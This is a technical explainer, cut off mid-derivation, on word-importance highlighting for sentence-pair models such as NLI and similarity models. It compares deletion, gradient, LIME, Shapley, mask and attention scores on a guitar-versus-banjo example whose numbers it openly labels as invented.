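# Word-Importance Highlighting for Sentence-Pair Models, and Why Highlighted Words Can Fail to Match the Decision

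## Sentence-pair models and what a highlight claims about them

Word-importance highlighting explains one output of a text model. A scoring method gives every input word an importance score, which is meant to measure how much the word contributed to that output. An interface then colours the words with the highest scores. The coloured words, or a list of them, are the highlight. The highlight is often easy to read for a model that rates film reviews. Wiegreffe and Pinter, in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, expect "loved" and "good" to matter for a five-star rating, and "the" and "movie" to matter very little.

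A sentence-pair model takes two texts and returns a label or score for the relation between them. For these models, it is harder to know in advance which words should be highlighted, because no single word expresses the relation.

### Four tasks on two texts

Natural language inference (NLI) means deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) gives an example premise in which thunder and lightning outside keep Bob from sleeping. This premise entails "Bob is awake" and contradicts "It is sunny outside".

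Paraphrase identification is the task of deciding whether two texts mean the same thing. For example, "why are vikings portrayed wearing horned helmets?" and "why did vikings have horns on their helmets?" are paraphrases. Semantic similarity measures how close two texts are in meaning. The usual test sets score it from 0 to 5, while many models return a score of at most 1. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that gives "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" a similarity of 0.76. Search engines score query-document relevance. For the query "how to tune a banjo", a tuning guide should score higher than a history of the instrument.

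Paraphrase and similarity are symmetric, so swapping the texts should change nothing. Entailment and relevance have a direction.

### From tokens to output

A cross-encoder reads both texts together, so words in one can attend to words in the other. The standard example is BERT, a pretrained network from Google that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). It splits the texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and joins them into one sequence with a classification marker at the start and a separator marker between the texts. Each token is initially represented by the sum of three vectors, one for the token, one for its position, and one for the text it belongs to. Twelve layers of self-attention (24 in the larger version) then update every vector with information from all the others. Finally, the network multiplies the classification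 marker's final vector C by a matrix of weights W, and softmax(CWᵀ) gives one probability per label. Some versions use a different last step, such as the BERT baseline in *Multi-Perspective Inferrer* (2019), which averages the final vectors of all tokens instead of using only C.

This mixing makes it harder to say what a single word contributed. Wiegreffe and Pinter give the example of a vector at the position of "movie" that draws only 80% of its content from "movie" and the rest from "the" and "good". In a cross-encoder, the content from other words can come from the other text.

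A Siamese encoder keeps the texts apart for longer. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, run each text separately through the same network, with the same weights, and average its output vectors into one vector per text, u and v. For similarity, the model returns the cosine of the angle between u and v. For NLI it joins u, v and their element-wise difference, and computes

softmax(W(u, v, |u − v|)).

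"Guitar" in one text therefore cannot influence how the network encodes "banjo" in the other. The two words interact only in the final comparison, after the network has averaged each into the vector for its whole sentence.

Developers accept this restriction for speed. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes a cross-encoder 49,995,000 runs, or about 65 hours on the hardware Reimers and Gurevych used. The Siamese encoder needs 10,000 runs, which take about five seconds, plus some quick arithmetic. But it can be less accurate. When Reimers and Gurevych tested both designs on arguments about a topic absent from training, the Siamese encoder's rank correlation was about 7 points lower, which they attributed to the cross-encoder's ability to compare the two texts word by word.

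Search systems in 2026 commonly combine the two, using a Siamese encoder to fetch candidate documents and a cross-encoder to rerank the short list. The same retrieval step supplies passages to language models that answer from documents. Developers also use similarity models to check generated text against a reference. Fact-checking is another pair task, in which a model compares a claim with evidence. In an example from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), the checker has to connect "the most populous county in the USA" with "Los Angeles County". Sun argues that users in such settings care how the model reached its answer because they have to decide whether to rely on it.

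### The guitar and the banjo

The running example comes from *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2021). The premise is "a man playing an electric guitar on stage" and the hypothesis is "a man playing banjo on the floor". The model correctly predicts contradiction. One scoring method, which rates each word on its own, ranks "man", "banjo", "guitar" and "a" highest.

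The model is the decomposable attention model of Parikh and colleagues, which is older than BERT and simple enough to follow by hand. As in a cross-encoder, words of one text attend to words of the other, but in the basic version each word enters with a fixed vector that takes no account of its neighbours. The model passes each word vector through a small network F and computes, for premise word i and hypothesis word j,

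eᵢⱼ = F(aᵢ)ᵀF(bⱼ),

which measures how strongly the two words align. Using these numbers as weights, it builds a counterpart βᵢ for each premise word, a weighted average of the word vectors in the hypothesis, and does the same in the other direction. A second network G compares each word with its counterpart, giving vᵢ = G([aᵢ, βᵢ]). The model sums these comparison vectors within each text, and a final classifier turns the two sums into label scores.

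The design aligns words and compares them without using word order. As a result, Parikh and colleagues report that their model, like its competitors, wrongly labels "A band playing with fans watching" and "A band watches the fans play" an entailment. The model still performs decently on this kind of data. The version that Chen and colleagues trained reached 86.62% accuracy on e-SNLI, a large NLI dataset in which people have also marked the words that support each label.

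Taken at face value, the highlighting means that the four coloured words counted for more than "playing", "electric", "stage" or "floor" when this model labelled this pair a contradiction. That is a claim about one model, one input and one output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, likewise treat heat maps as testable claims about relative relevance. They also describe, without endorsing it, an assumption behind such displays, that the parts of the input contribute independently.

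The highlights don't show whether the model compared "guitar" with "banjo" or reacted to each word separately. They also don't show whether the four words would justify the label to a person.

People read the display looking for a justification, and only some of the coloured words seem to provide one. "Guitar" and "banjo" fit a prediction of contradiction. But "man" occurs in both texts, which makes it odd evidence for a contradiction, and "a" is an article with almost no content. "Stage" and "floor" also visibly conflict, yet they are uncoloured. Chen and colleagues call "man" and "a" intuitively irrelevant to the prediction and the explanation untrustworthy. They may be right, but their judgement comes from reading the two sentences, which is not enough to establish what the network computed.

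### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model's output depended on. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility also does not depend on whether the model is right.

Wiegreffe and Pinter illustrate the gap between plausible and faithful explanations with a system that forecasts rain. An explanation citing atmospheric pressure sounds more plausible than one citing an angry god of thunder. But if the system did base its forecast on the god of thunder, the second explanation is the faithful one, and the designer needs to see it. The reverse case, a convincing but unfaithful explanation, is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who consults a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and mistakes such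 an explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a fictional highlighter that shows why helping users is weak evidence of faithfulness. It colours random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would soon do better with it, because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness altogether, since people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

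This problem arises on NLI when model highlights are compared with human ones. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes the rules that the e-SNLI annotators followed. For a contradiction they had to mark at least one word in each text, for entailment at least one word in the premise, and for neutral pairs they could mark words only in the hypothesis. A highlight that colours premise words on a neutral pair therefore disagrees with the annotators even if the model used those words.

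### Three causes that look alike

Colour on "man" and "a" could come about in three ways, and the screen would look the same each time.

The evidence may be a relation between words. "Guitar" and "banjo" conflict only if both sentences describe the same man in the same scene, since two different men could play one each. If the model counts the instruments as a conflict only when "man" matches "man", then a score that credits "man" is correct. An effect that arises only from two or more words together is called an interaction. Opitz and colleagues point out that similarity scores consist of such effects, because the model multiplies one text's vector by the other's. Highlighting each word in a single colour doesn't show which words acted together.

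Or the model may rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data without establishing the relation between the texts. In a hypothetical example, if hypotheses beginning with "a man" had been labeled contradictions unusually often in training, the model could get this pair right largely from those two words. The highlight would then accurately show what the model relied on, even though the model is flawed.

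The remaining possibility is that the score is wrong, and "a" had little or no influence on the output. There is some reason to suspect this, because Chen and colleagues ran five scoring methods on the same model and pair, and the top words differed. Two methods highlighted mostly words in the premise, while another focused on the hypothesis but did not highlight "guitar". The methods cannot all be right unless they measure different kinds of importance.

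Each case needs a different fix. A relation needs a display that shows words in combination, a shortcut needs work on the training data or the model, and a wrong score needs a better scoring method. Someone who mistakes a wrong score for a shortcut may retrain a model that didn't need it.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The obvious way to check a highlight without asking for anyone's opinion is to change the input and watch the output. Such a change, for instance deleting, masking or replacing a word, is a perturbation. DeYoung and colleagues define two measures on this basis. Write x for the input pair, r for the highlighted words, x \ r for the pair without them, and j for the label the model predicted. The model's probability for that label is m(x)ⱼ. Then

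comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x \ r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Comprehensiveness is how much the probability of label j falls when the highlighted words are removed. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only the highlighted words are kept. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, where a low sufficiency score means that the highlighted words were enough. Because j is the label the model predicted, both measures also apply when the prediction is wrong.

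The table applies them to the running example, where "man" and "a" refer to the opening words of the hypothesis. All three probabilities are invented.

| Input | Premise | Hypothesis | Probability of contradiction (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pair | a man playing an electric guitar on stage | a man playing banjo on the floor | 0.92 |
| Highlighted words removed | a man playing an electric on stage | playing on the floor | 0.40 |
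| Highlighted words only | guitar | a man banjo | 0.85 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.40 = 0.52, and sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.85 = 0.07. The highlight does well on both measures, because the probability drops sharply when the four words are deleted and only slightly when they are the only words kept. If the probability had fallen only to 0.90 after the deletion, comprehensiveness would have been 0.02, and the claim that these words mattered most would look doubtful. Either measure can also be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the probability rose when the supposedly important words were deleted.

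Importance scores are continuous, so someone has to decide how many words count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues either take as many as human annotators marked on average, or repeat the calculation for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens and average the results. They also score words at random, because the other results are hard to interpret without that comparison. On e-SNLI, random scores gave an average sufficiency of 0.487, where lower is better. LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the outputs on many perturbed copies of the input, gave 0.389, which looks poor on its own but is better than random. The difference in comprehensiveness, where higher is better, was much larger, at 0.437 for LIME and 0.081 for random scores.

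Their results also show that more plausible highlights can be less faithful. For the same model on film reviews, highlights from attention weights agreed better than LIME's with the words people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, on a measure of how high the scores rank those words). But LIME's highlights scored higher on comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129).

Even a comprehensiveness of 0.52 would not resolve the puzzle of "man" and "a", because the test removes all four words at once, and "guitar" and "banjo" might account for the entire drop in probability. Deleting only "man" and "a" would be more informative, but it leaves "playing banjo on the floor", a fragment that may change the output because it is unlike the hypotheses the model was trained on. If the probability did fall, the model could still be relying on a relation between the words or on a shortcut.

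## How each word of a pair gets its score

### Deleting one word at a time

The simplest scoring method deletes one word, runs the model again and records how far the output moved. With m(x)ⱼ still standing for the probability of the predicted label j, the leave-one-out score of word i is

sᵢ = m(x)ⱼ − m(x \ xᵢ)ⱼ

This score is the comprehensiveness of a one-word highlight. The method runs the model once on the whole pair and once for each word, so the running example, with eight words in the premise and seven in the hypothesis, takes 16 runs. "Man" in the premise and "man" in the hypothesis are separate inputs with separate scores, but a plain list of top words doesn't show this.

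The formula explains the probability of the predicted label. But a user may want to know why the model chose contradiction over neutral, or over entailment. The score is then the fall in the margin between the probability of contradiction and that of the other label. The table shows all three versions of the score for five words of the running example, using invented numbers.

| Word deleted | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment | Fall in contradiction | Fall in margin over neutral | Fall in margin over entailment |
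|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.02 | | | |
| guitar (premise) | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| stage (premise) | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| man (hypothesis) | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| banjo (hypothesis) | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| floor (hypothesis) | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Highlighting the two top-scoring words would mark "banjo" and "man" if the scores use the probability of contradiction, "man" and "guitar" if they use the margin over neutral, and "banjo" and "guitar" if they use the margin over entailment. The model and its outputs are the same in all three cases. "Man" ranks high in the first two cases because deleting it shifts probability to neutral, which would happen if the conflict depended on both sentences describing the same man.

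Kim, Jang and Allan (2020), in *Explaining Text Matching on Neural Natural Language Inference*, score words for three roles, using a different model output for each. They use the probability of contradiction for "conflict" words, the probability of entailment for "match" words, and the probability of neutral for "mismatch" words, which are hypothesis words that the premise does not support. One token can score high for more than one role.

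A similarity model has a single output, so there is no label to choose, but the sign of each word's score matters. For "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing", deleting "men" from one text would probably lower the similarity, giving the word a positive score, while deleting "two" might raise it, giving a negative score. Negative scores show which words keep the similarity from being higher, and an interface that colours only the highest positive scores leaves those words out.

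### Gradients and the choice of baseline

A gradient replaces the separate deletions with one calculation. Each token enters the network as a vector xᵢ, and the gradient of the chosen output f gives the rate at which f changes as each coordinate d of that vector changes. Gradient times input is

sᵢ = Σ_d xᵢ,d · ∂f/∂xᵢ,d

Gradient-times-input estimates how far the model's output f would fall if a word's vector shrank to zero and f kept changing at the same rate throughout. One forward and one backward pass score every word in both texts. A simpler variant, saliency, takes the absolute value of the gradient, so it doesn't show whether a word raised or lowered the output.

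However, the rate rarely stays the same. Kim and colleagues found that gradient methods often underestimate the importance of "not", even though deleting it may turn an entailment into a contradiction.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line. The line runs from a baseline input x′, an uninformative input such as all-zero vectors, to the real one:

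sᵢ = Σ_d (xᵢ,d − x′ᵢ,d) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ,d dα

Here α is the position on the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. Software replaces the integral with a sum over many points. Kim and colleagues used 300, the default in their implementation, so the method took 300 runs per pair.

The scores of all tokens add up to f(x) − f(x′), so what a highlight means depends on the baseline. For a sentence pair, the baseline can blank both texts or only one. Suppose the model gives contradiction a probability of 0.33 when both texts are blank and 0.60 when only the premise is blank (both numbers are invented). If the baseline blanks both texts, the scores add up to 0.92 − 0.33 = 0.59 and are spread over both. If it blanks only the premise, they add up to 0.92 − 0.60 = 0.32 and are spread over the premise words alone. The hypothesis word "banjo" then scores exactly zero, because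 its vector is the same in the baseline as in the real input.

The same arithmetic applies to the classification and separator markers, which score zero if the baseline keeps them in place. If the baseline blanks them, they receive a share of the total, and an interface that shows only words will display scores that no longer add up to the change in output. Methods that delete tokens should keep the separator, since without it the model loses a marker of where the premise ends.

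Gradient scores are computed for tokens, so when the vocabulary splits a word into pieces, the interface has to combine their scores. Kim and colleagues use the highest score among the pieces. If "banjo" were split into two pieces with invented scores of 0.20 and 0.17, this rule would score it 0.20 and rank it below "man" at 0.34. Adding the scores would give 0.37 and rank "banjo" first.

### LIME and Shapley values

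LIME deletes words in random combinations. It records each perturbed copy as a list z of ones and zeros, one for each word kept or deleted, runs the model on all the copies, and fits

f(z) ≈ w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ

by a regression in which copies closer to the original count for more. The slope wᵢ is the score of word i. The default setting uses 5,000 copies per input, which makes LIME far more expensive than deleting each word once.

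LIME was designed for a single input. In *Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference* (2019), Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues ran it twice, once on the premise with the hypothesis intact and once on the hypothesis with the premise intact. Perturbing one text at a time can give considerably different scores from perturbing both together. In the invented table, the probability of contradiction is 0.92 with both instruments present, 0.62 without "guitar" and 0.55 without "banjo". Suppose it is 0.50 without either. When LIME perturbs only the premise, every copy contains "banjo", and removing "guitar" lowers the probability by 0.92 − 0.62 = 0.30. When LIME perturbs both texts, some copies lack "banjo", and in those removing "guitar" lowers the probability by only 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05. If half the copies lack "banjo" and all count equally, the slope for "guitar" is about 0.18.

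Shapley values, which come from game theory, average in this way systematically. The score of a word is its average effect over every possible set of other words:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

where n is the number of words, S runs over all sets that leave out word i, and f(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. Considering only the two instruments, "guitar" gets 0.175 and "banjo" gets 0.245. Together they make 0.42, exactly the fall from 0.92 to 0.50 when both disappear. The leave-one-out scores of 0.30 and 0.37 add up to 0.67, because they count the effect that the two words share twice.

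Calculating exact Shapley values for all 15 words of the running example would take 2¹⁵ = 32,768 model runs, and 40 tokens would take about a trillion. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, therefore estimates the values. A common version samples sets of words and fits a regression much like LIME's, but chooses the weights so that the slopes approximate Shapley values.

A Shapley value calculation can treat all 15 words as one group, or hold one text fixed and divide the credit among the words of the other. It also needs a rule for absent words, such as deleting them or replacing them with a mask token. Some of the word sets it runs through the model come from only one text, so part of the score depends on how the model handles an empty premise or an empty hypothesis.

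### Learned masks

A learned mask comes from a search for the fewest words on which the model still makes the same prediction. It gives each word a switch zᵢ, multiplies the word's vector by it, and minimises

D(m(x), m(z ⊙ x)) + λ Σᵢ P(zᵢ ≠ 0)

D measures how much the model's output changes under the mask, and the sum is the expected number of words kept. λ sets how much change is acceptable for a shorter highlight. Because an on-off switch has no useful gradient, the method learns the probability that each word stays and uses that probability as the word's score.

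Chen and colleagues learn a new mask over both texts for every pair. In the version that masks groups of words, they sample 100 to 1,000 masked copies and train for up to 100 rounds. In *Assessing Word Importance Using Models Trained for Semantic Tasks*, Javorský, Bojar and Yvon (2023) instead train a second network once. It takes the pair model's internal vectors as input and outputs a mask for any new sentence, so most of the computation happens before anyone asks for an explanation. During training, it masks only the premise.

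Because the mask keeps as few words as possible, it can drop "electric" if "guitar" gives the model much the same information. "Electric" then gets a low score even if the model used it.

Javorský and colleagues also rescale the scores within each sentence, so that the lowest word gets 0 and the highest gets 1. With the invented falls in contradiction, and the remaining words at 0, "guitar" and "banjo" each get 1 and "man" gets 0.92. The top two words are now "guitar" and "banjo", whereas before rescaling they were "banjo" and "man". Rescaling each text separately guarantees that both have a strongly coloured word, even when the model did not use one of them. This is a serious drawback for anyone trying to find out whether the model compared the texts.

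They wanted to measure how much a word contributes to the meaning of its sentence, and they tested this by applying scores from one task to another. They trained one model on NLI and another on paraphrase identification, then removed the words with the lowest NLI scores from the paraphrase model's input. Removing about a third of the tokens from both sentences lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, compared with 15.1 points when they removed the same number at random. With half the tokens removed, the paraphrase model still reached 78.0% accuracy, 18.3 points higher than after random removal.

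The result is good evidence that the scores pick out words that matter for meaning in general. It is weaker evidence about individual predictions, because the scores come from one model and the accuracy from another. Nouns, verbs and adjectives scored higher on average than determiners, so "a" would usually rank low. But the NLI scores for the same word varied widely with context.

Punctuation was an exception, because the paraphrase model gave it higher scores than expected. Javorský and colleagues suspect that this comes from their paraphrase data, in which some texts contain two sentences and are paired as paraphrases only with other two-sentence texts. If they are right, full stops helped the model judge whether two texts were paraphrases. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) leaves punctuation and formatting tokens out of its scores to reduce noise, which would have hidden this cue.

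### Attention weights and the dispute over them

Attention weights are the cheapest scores of all, because the model computes them anyway. In a network such as BERT, the weight that token i gives to token j is

αᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢᵀkⱼ / √d)

where q and k are vectors that the layer derives from the tokens and d is their length. The weights for token i add up to 1 and set how much of each token's content goes into its next vector. The smaller BERT has 12 layers with 12 such sets of weights, called heads, so every ordered pair of tokens has 144 weights and someone has to decide how to combine them. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, describes two common rules. One averages the heads of the last layer, and the other, attention rollout, multiplies the weights through all the layers.

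In a sentence pair, attention includes weights within each text as well as between the texts, and a single score per word merges them. The weights don't depend on which output is being explained, so they are the same whether the question is why the model preferred contradiction to neutral or to entailment. They also can't be negative, so they can't show which words counted against the prediction.

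In 2019, researchers began to dispute whether attention weights explain anything. Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2025) summarise the dispute in *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*. Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* showed that on some tasks very different attention weights could accompany the same prediction. If the weights on "guitar" and "banjo" could move to "a" and "on" without affecting the output, it is hard to see how the original weights explain that output. Serrano and Smith added that a model could lose words with high weights and still make nearly the same prediction.

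Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that attention does reflect the model's process, though not necessarily in a form that people can follow. They argue that even if other weights would have worked, the weights the model used may still have played a part. They test whether the model needs its attention layer. If something simpler can replace the layer without hurting performance, the attention weights are unlikely to explain much.

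That condition changes the argument for pairs. Nguyen and colleagues cite a finding by Vashishth and colleagues that attention does little more than a simple gate in tasks on a single text. In a pair model, attention may be the main way information passes between the texts. If every weight in the decomposable attention model were equal, the model would compare each premise word with the same average of the hypothesis, so it would never compare "guitar" with "banjo" specifically.

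Even where the attention layer is necessary, its weights are better evidence of which words the model compared than of which comparisons decided the prediction. A weight of 0.9 between "man" and "man" shows that the model aligned the two words, but the comparison network then processes them, and its result may hardly affect the label.

### Checking scores against human highlights

Much of the published evidence on pairs compares a method's highlights with the words that people marked in e-SNLI. Camburu and colleagues created this dataset in 2018 by adding explanations to SNLI, an existing NLI collection. They asked annotators to focus on non-obvious elements and not on parts of the premise that the hypothesis repeats. Nguyen and colleagues found that annotators marked 18% of words. In the training set, about half of the marked words are nouns and 22% are verbs, but nearly 16% are determiners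 such as "a".

Under those instructions, nobody should mark "man" in the running example, because both texts contain it. A method that ranks "man" first therefore scores lower, even if the model relied on the match.

Thorne and colleagues ran the early test of this kind and presented it as the first attempt to explain classifiers of sentence pairs. Their model encoded each sentence separately with an LSTM, a network that reads word by word, and then applied attention between the two. It labelled about 81% of pairs correctly. They compared three ways of choosing words:

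- thresholded attention, which highlights every word whose weight exceeds a cutoff
- LIME, run once per sentence
- Anchors, also run once per sentence, which looks for a set of words that keeps the label unchanged while other words are substituted

The measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of highlighted words that people had marked) with recall (the share of marked words that the method highlighted).

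| Method | Premise F1 | Hypothesis F1 | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded attention | 19.6 | 39.9 | 0.01 |
| Attention with extra training terms | 22.2 | 57.8 | not given |
| Anchors | 27.1 | 58.0 | 10 |
| LIME | 53.7 | 61.6 | 64 |
| Every word highlighted (estimate) | about 31 | about 52 | 0 |

The last row estimates the score for highlighting every word, using the precision that Thorne and colleagues report for this (18.5% on the premise and 35.2% on the hypothesis) and a recall of 100%. Plain attention agreed with people less than highlighting every word would have. Anchors also agreed less on the premise, where it found only 20% of the marked words. LIME was clearly better than highlighting every word on the premise, but on the hypothesis it led by about ten points and took more than a minute to compute.

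The extra training terms pushed the attention weights to concentrate on a few words. One term also built in the e-SNLI rule that neutral pairs have no marked words in the premise. Part of the improvement on hypothesis words may therefore come from teaching the model the annotators' conventions.

None of these numbers measures faithfulness. Thorne and colleagues also trained a network directly on the human highlights, and it had the best F1 on both texts, at 55.7 and 65.4. It favoured words that often appear in highlights, such as "man", "woman" and "dog". A network can therefore get a high F1 by predicting which words people tend to mark, regardless of which words the classifier used. When the classifier gets a pair wrong, the human highlight justifies a label that the classifier did not output, so a faithful method should produce a different highlight.

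Nguyen and colleagues made a similar comparison for attention alone, on the entailment pairs of e-SNLI. They posted the study in 2025, but it uses LSTM encoders, so it belongs with the older evidence. As a simple alternative to attention, they scored each word by its total similarity to the content words of the other sentence. These scores correlated moderately with the human highlights, at 0.52. The attention weights fell mostly on determiners and punctuation and often missed the verbs, nouns and adjectives that people chose. At 85% of the cutoffs they tried, the human highlights matched the similarity scores better than the attention weights did.

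They conclude that attention between such encoders has very low plausibility. They also point out that some hypothesis words in SNLI predict the label by themselves, so low plausibility could mean that the attention weights accurately show a shortcut.

### Training a network to explain

LIME is slow because it starts from nothing for every pair. Kim and colleagues moved that work into training. They took a BERT cross-encoder for NLI and added three small output layers, which give each token a score for match, conflict and mismatch. The training needs no human highlights:

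1. Delete random spans of tokens from the joined pair, to make 20 perturbed copies.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and find the deletion that lowers the relevant probability most, with a penalty for deletions of more than three tokens.
3. If the fall after the penalty is large enough (0.3), train the output layer to give high scores to the deleted tokens.

Once trained, the network produces the label and the scores in a single run. The additional layers did not significantly change its accuracy on the original task (84.5% compared with 84.4%).

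For the evaluation, people tagged words in pairs from MNLI, an NLI dataset with more varied text than SNLI. The table shows how often a method's top word was one people had tagged as a conflict.

| Method | Average runs per pair | Top word tagged as conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | none | 28.9% |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 42.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 300 | 55.9% |
| Leave-one-out | 39.8 | 60.1% |
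| LIME | 5,000 | 63.7% |
| Saliency | 1 | 70.5% |
| Trained explainer | 1 | 75.0% |

Using more computation did not reliably increase agreement. Saliency, the simplest method on the list, did better than LIME with a tiny fraction of the computation. Kim and colleagues also tried deleting random spans and scoring each token by the largest change caused by any deletion that included it. This method found conflict words in only 39.8% of cases, although it did better than leave-one-out on mismatch words.

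Surprisingly, the explainer did better than the deletions it learned from, likely in part because it uses the classifier's internal vectors. When Kim and colleagues trained the same explainer in a separate network, starting from a BERT that had not learned NLI, its figure for conflict fell from 75.0% to 62.5%. On the premise "I don't know um do you do a lot of camping" and the hypothesis "I know exactly", the separate network gave "camping" a high conflict score, though the word conflicts with nothing in the hypothesis.

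Comparing highlights with human tags again tests plausibility, and the e-SNLI results show how lenient this test can be. The trained explainer reached an F1 of 66.0 on the hypothesis, with 100% recall but 49.2% precision. At the cutoff that gave the best F1, it highlighted every word the annotators had marked and about as many others.

Kim and colleagues ran one test of the model itself, deleting tokens from 2,000 contradiction pairs in order of their conflict scores. Accuracy fell fastest with the trained explainer's order. This is better evidence that the scores reflect the model's behavior, but the explainer had learned to predict the effects of deletion, which is also what the test measured.

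Mihaila's more recent explainer instead learns to predict which words people marked, using 24 attention weights per token from BERT's last layer. A language model supplied the training highlights for two of the three tasks, all of which use single texts. On each task, the explainer agreed with human highlights better than 13 other methods did. On hate speech, for example, its F1 was 0.473, against 0.396 for the best of the other methods. But because it trains on human judgements, and only on correct predictions, its scores could look sensible on a pair that the model had classified for a bad reason.

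### Language models that judge pairs

Developers can also put both texts into a prompt and have a generative language model write the label. The scoring methods still apply in principle, and Sun lists several recent adaptations. But the input now contains instructions as well as the two texts, so words such as "contradiction" in the prompt can receive scores of their own. The output to explain is also less obvious. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* uses the log-probability of the whole answer:

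SLP(x, y) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer. If the model writes only "contradiction", this is close to explaining a classifier's label. If it writes "contradiction, because a guitar is not a banjo", the sum also covers the reason, and "guitar" and "banjo" may score highly because the answer repeats them. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that one method gives different maps for a single generated token and for a whole span, and argues that a score has no meaning until someone states which of these it explains.

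The order of the texts also matters because most of these models are decoder-only, so each token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. With the premise first, "banjo" can attend to "guitar", but "guitar" can't attend to "banjo". One scoring method, Progressive Inference, relies on this property. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes the method as taking the classifier's intermediate prediction after each token and scoring the token by the change from the previous prediction. This would credit the clash of instruments to "banjo", since there is no clash before that word. Putting the hypothesis first would move the credit to "guitar".

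Newer methods for decoder-only models mostly refine the gradient. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, 2026) adds second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes, and combines them with the influence of tokens on one another across layers and the information lost by masking each token. It reports more faithful scores than existing methods in text generation. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of its gradient-based scores beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Its datasets test translation and the prediction of a passage's last word, where the answer depends on the context differently than a verdict on two texts does. These results are a reason to try the scores on pairs, but a developer would need to repeat the deletion tests on the pair task before relying on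 them.

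## Why one score per word loses the relation between the texts

Deletion, gradient, mask and attention methods all give each word a single score. But a contradiction between two sentences depends on how their words combine, and single-word scores don't represent combinations. Two toy models illustrate this.

### Two models with the same highlight

Suppose a model's prediction depends on only two words, "guitar" in the premise and "banjo" in the hypothesis. The model gives contradiction a probability of 0.3 when neither word is present and 0.9 when both are. When only one of them is present, an AND model stays at 0.3 because it requires both words, while an OR model rises to 0.9 because it requires just one.

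The leave-one-out score of each word is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 in the AND model and 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 in the OR model.

With two words, the Shapley value is the average of a word's effect when it arrives first and its effect when it arrives second:

AND: ½(0.3 − 0.3) + ½(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.3

OR: ½(0.9 − 0.3) + ½(0.9 − 0.9) = 0.3

The interaction term measures the part of the effect that neither word has alone:

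I = f(both) − f(guitar) − f(banjo) + f(neither)

It is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.3 = +0.6 for the AND model and 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.3 = −0.6 for the OR model. The table also includes a model in which the two effects add up.

| | AND model | OR model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither word | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| One word alone | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Both words | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out, each word | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
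| Shapley value, each word | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Interaction term | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

The Shapley highlight is the same for all three models, even though removing one instrument changes the AND model's prediction but not the OR model's. Someone who wanted to change the prediction would therefore need to know which model they had.

Leave-one-out does separate the models, but it gives both words in the OR model a score of zero. A user would see neither instrument highlighted and might conclude that the two words had no effect, even though together they account for the whole rise from 0.3 to 0.9.

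The identical scores would also arise with methods other than the Shapley formula. The two words are interchangeable in each model, and together they raise the probability by 0.6. Any method whose scores add up to that rise, and which gives interchangeable words equal scores, has to give each word 0.3.

Could a cleverer choice of scores do better? Write a₁ and a₂ for the effect of adding each word alone, so that adding both has the effect a₁ + a₂ + I. Suppose a user reads the scores s₁ and s₂ as predictions and adds them to predict the joint effect. The three prediction errors are

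a₁ − s₁, a₂ − s₂ and a₁ + a₂ + I − s₁ − s₂.

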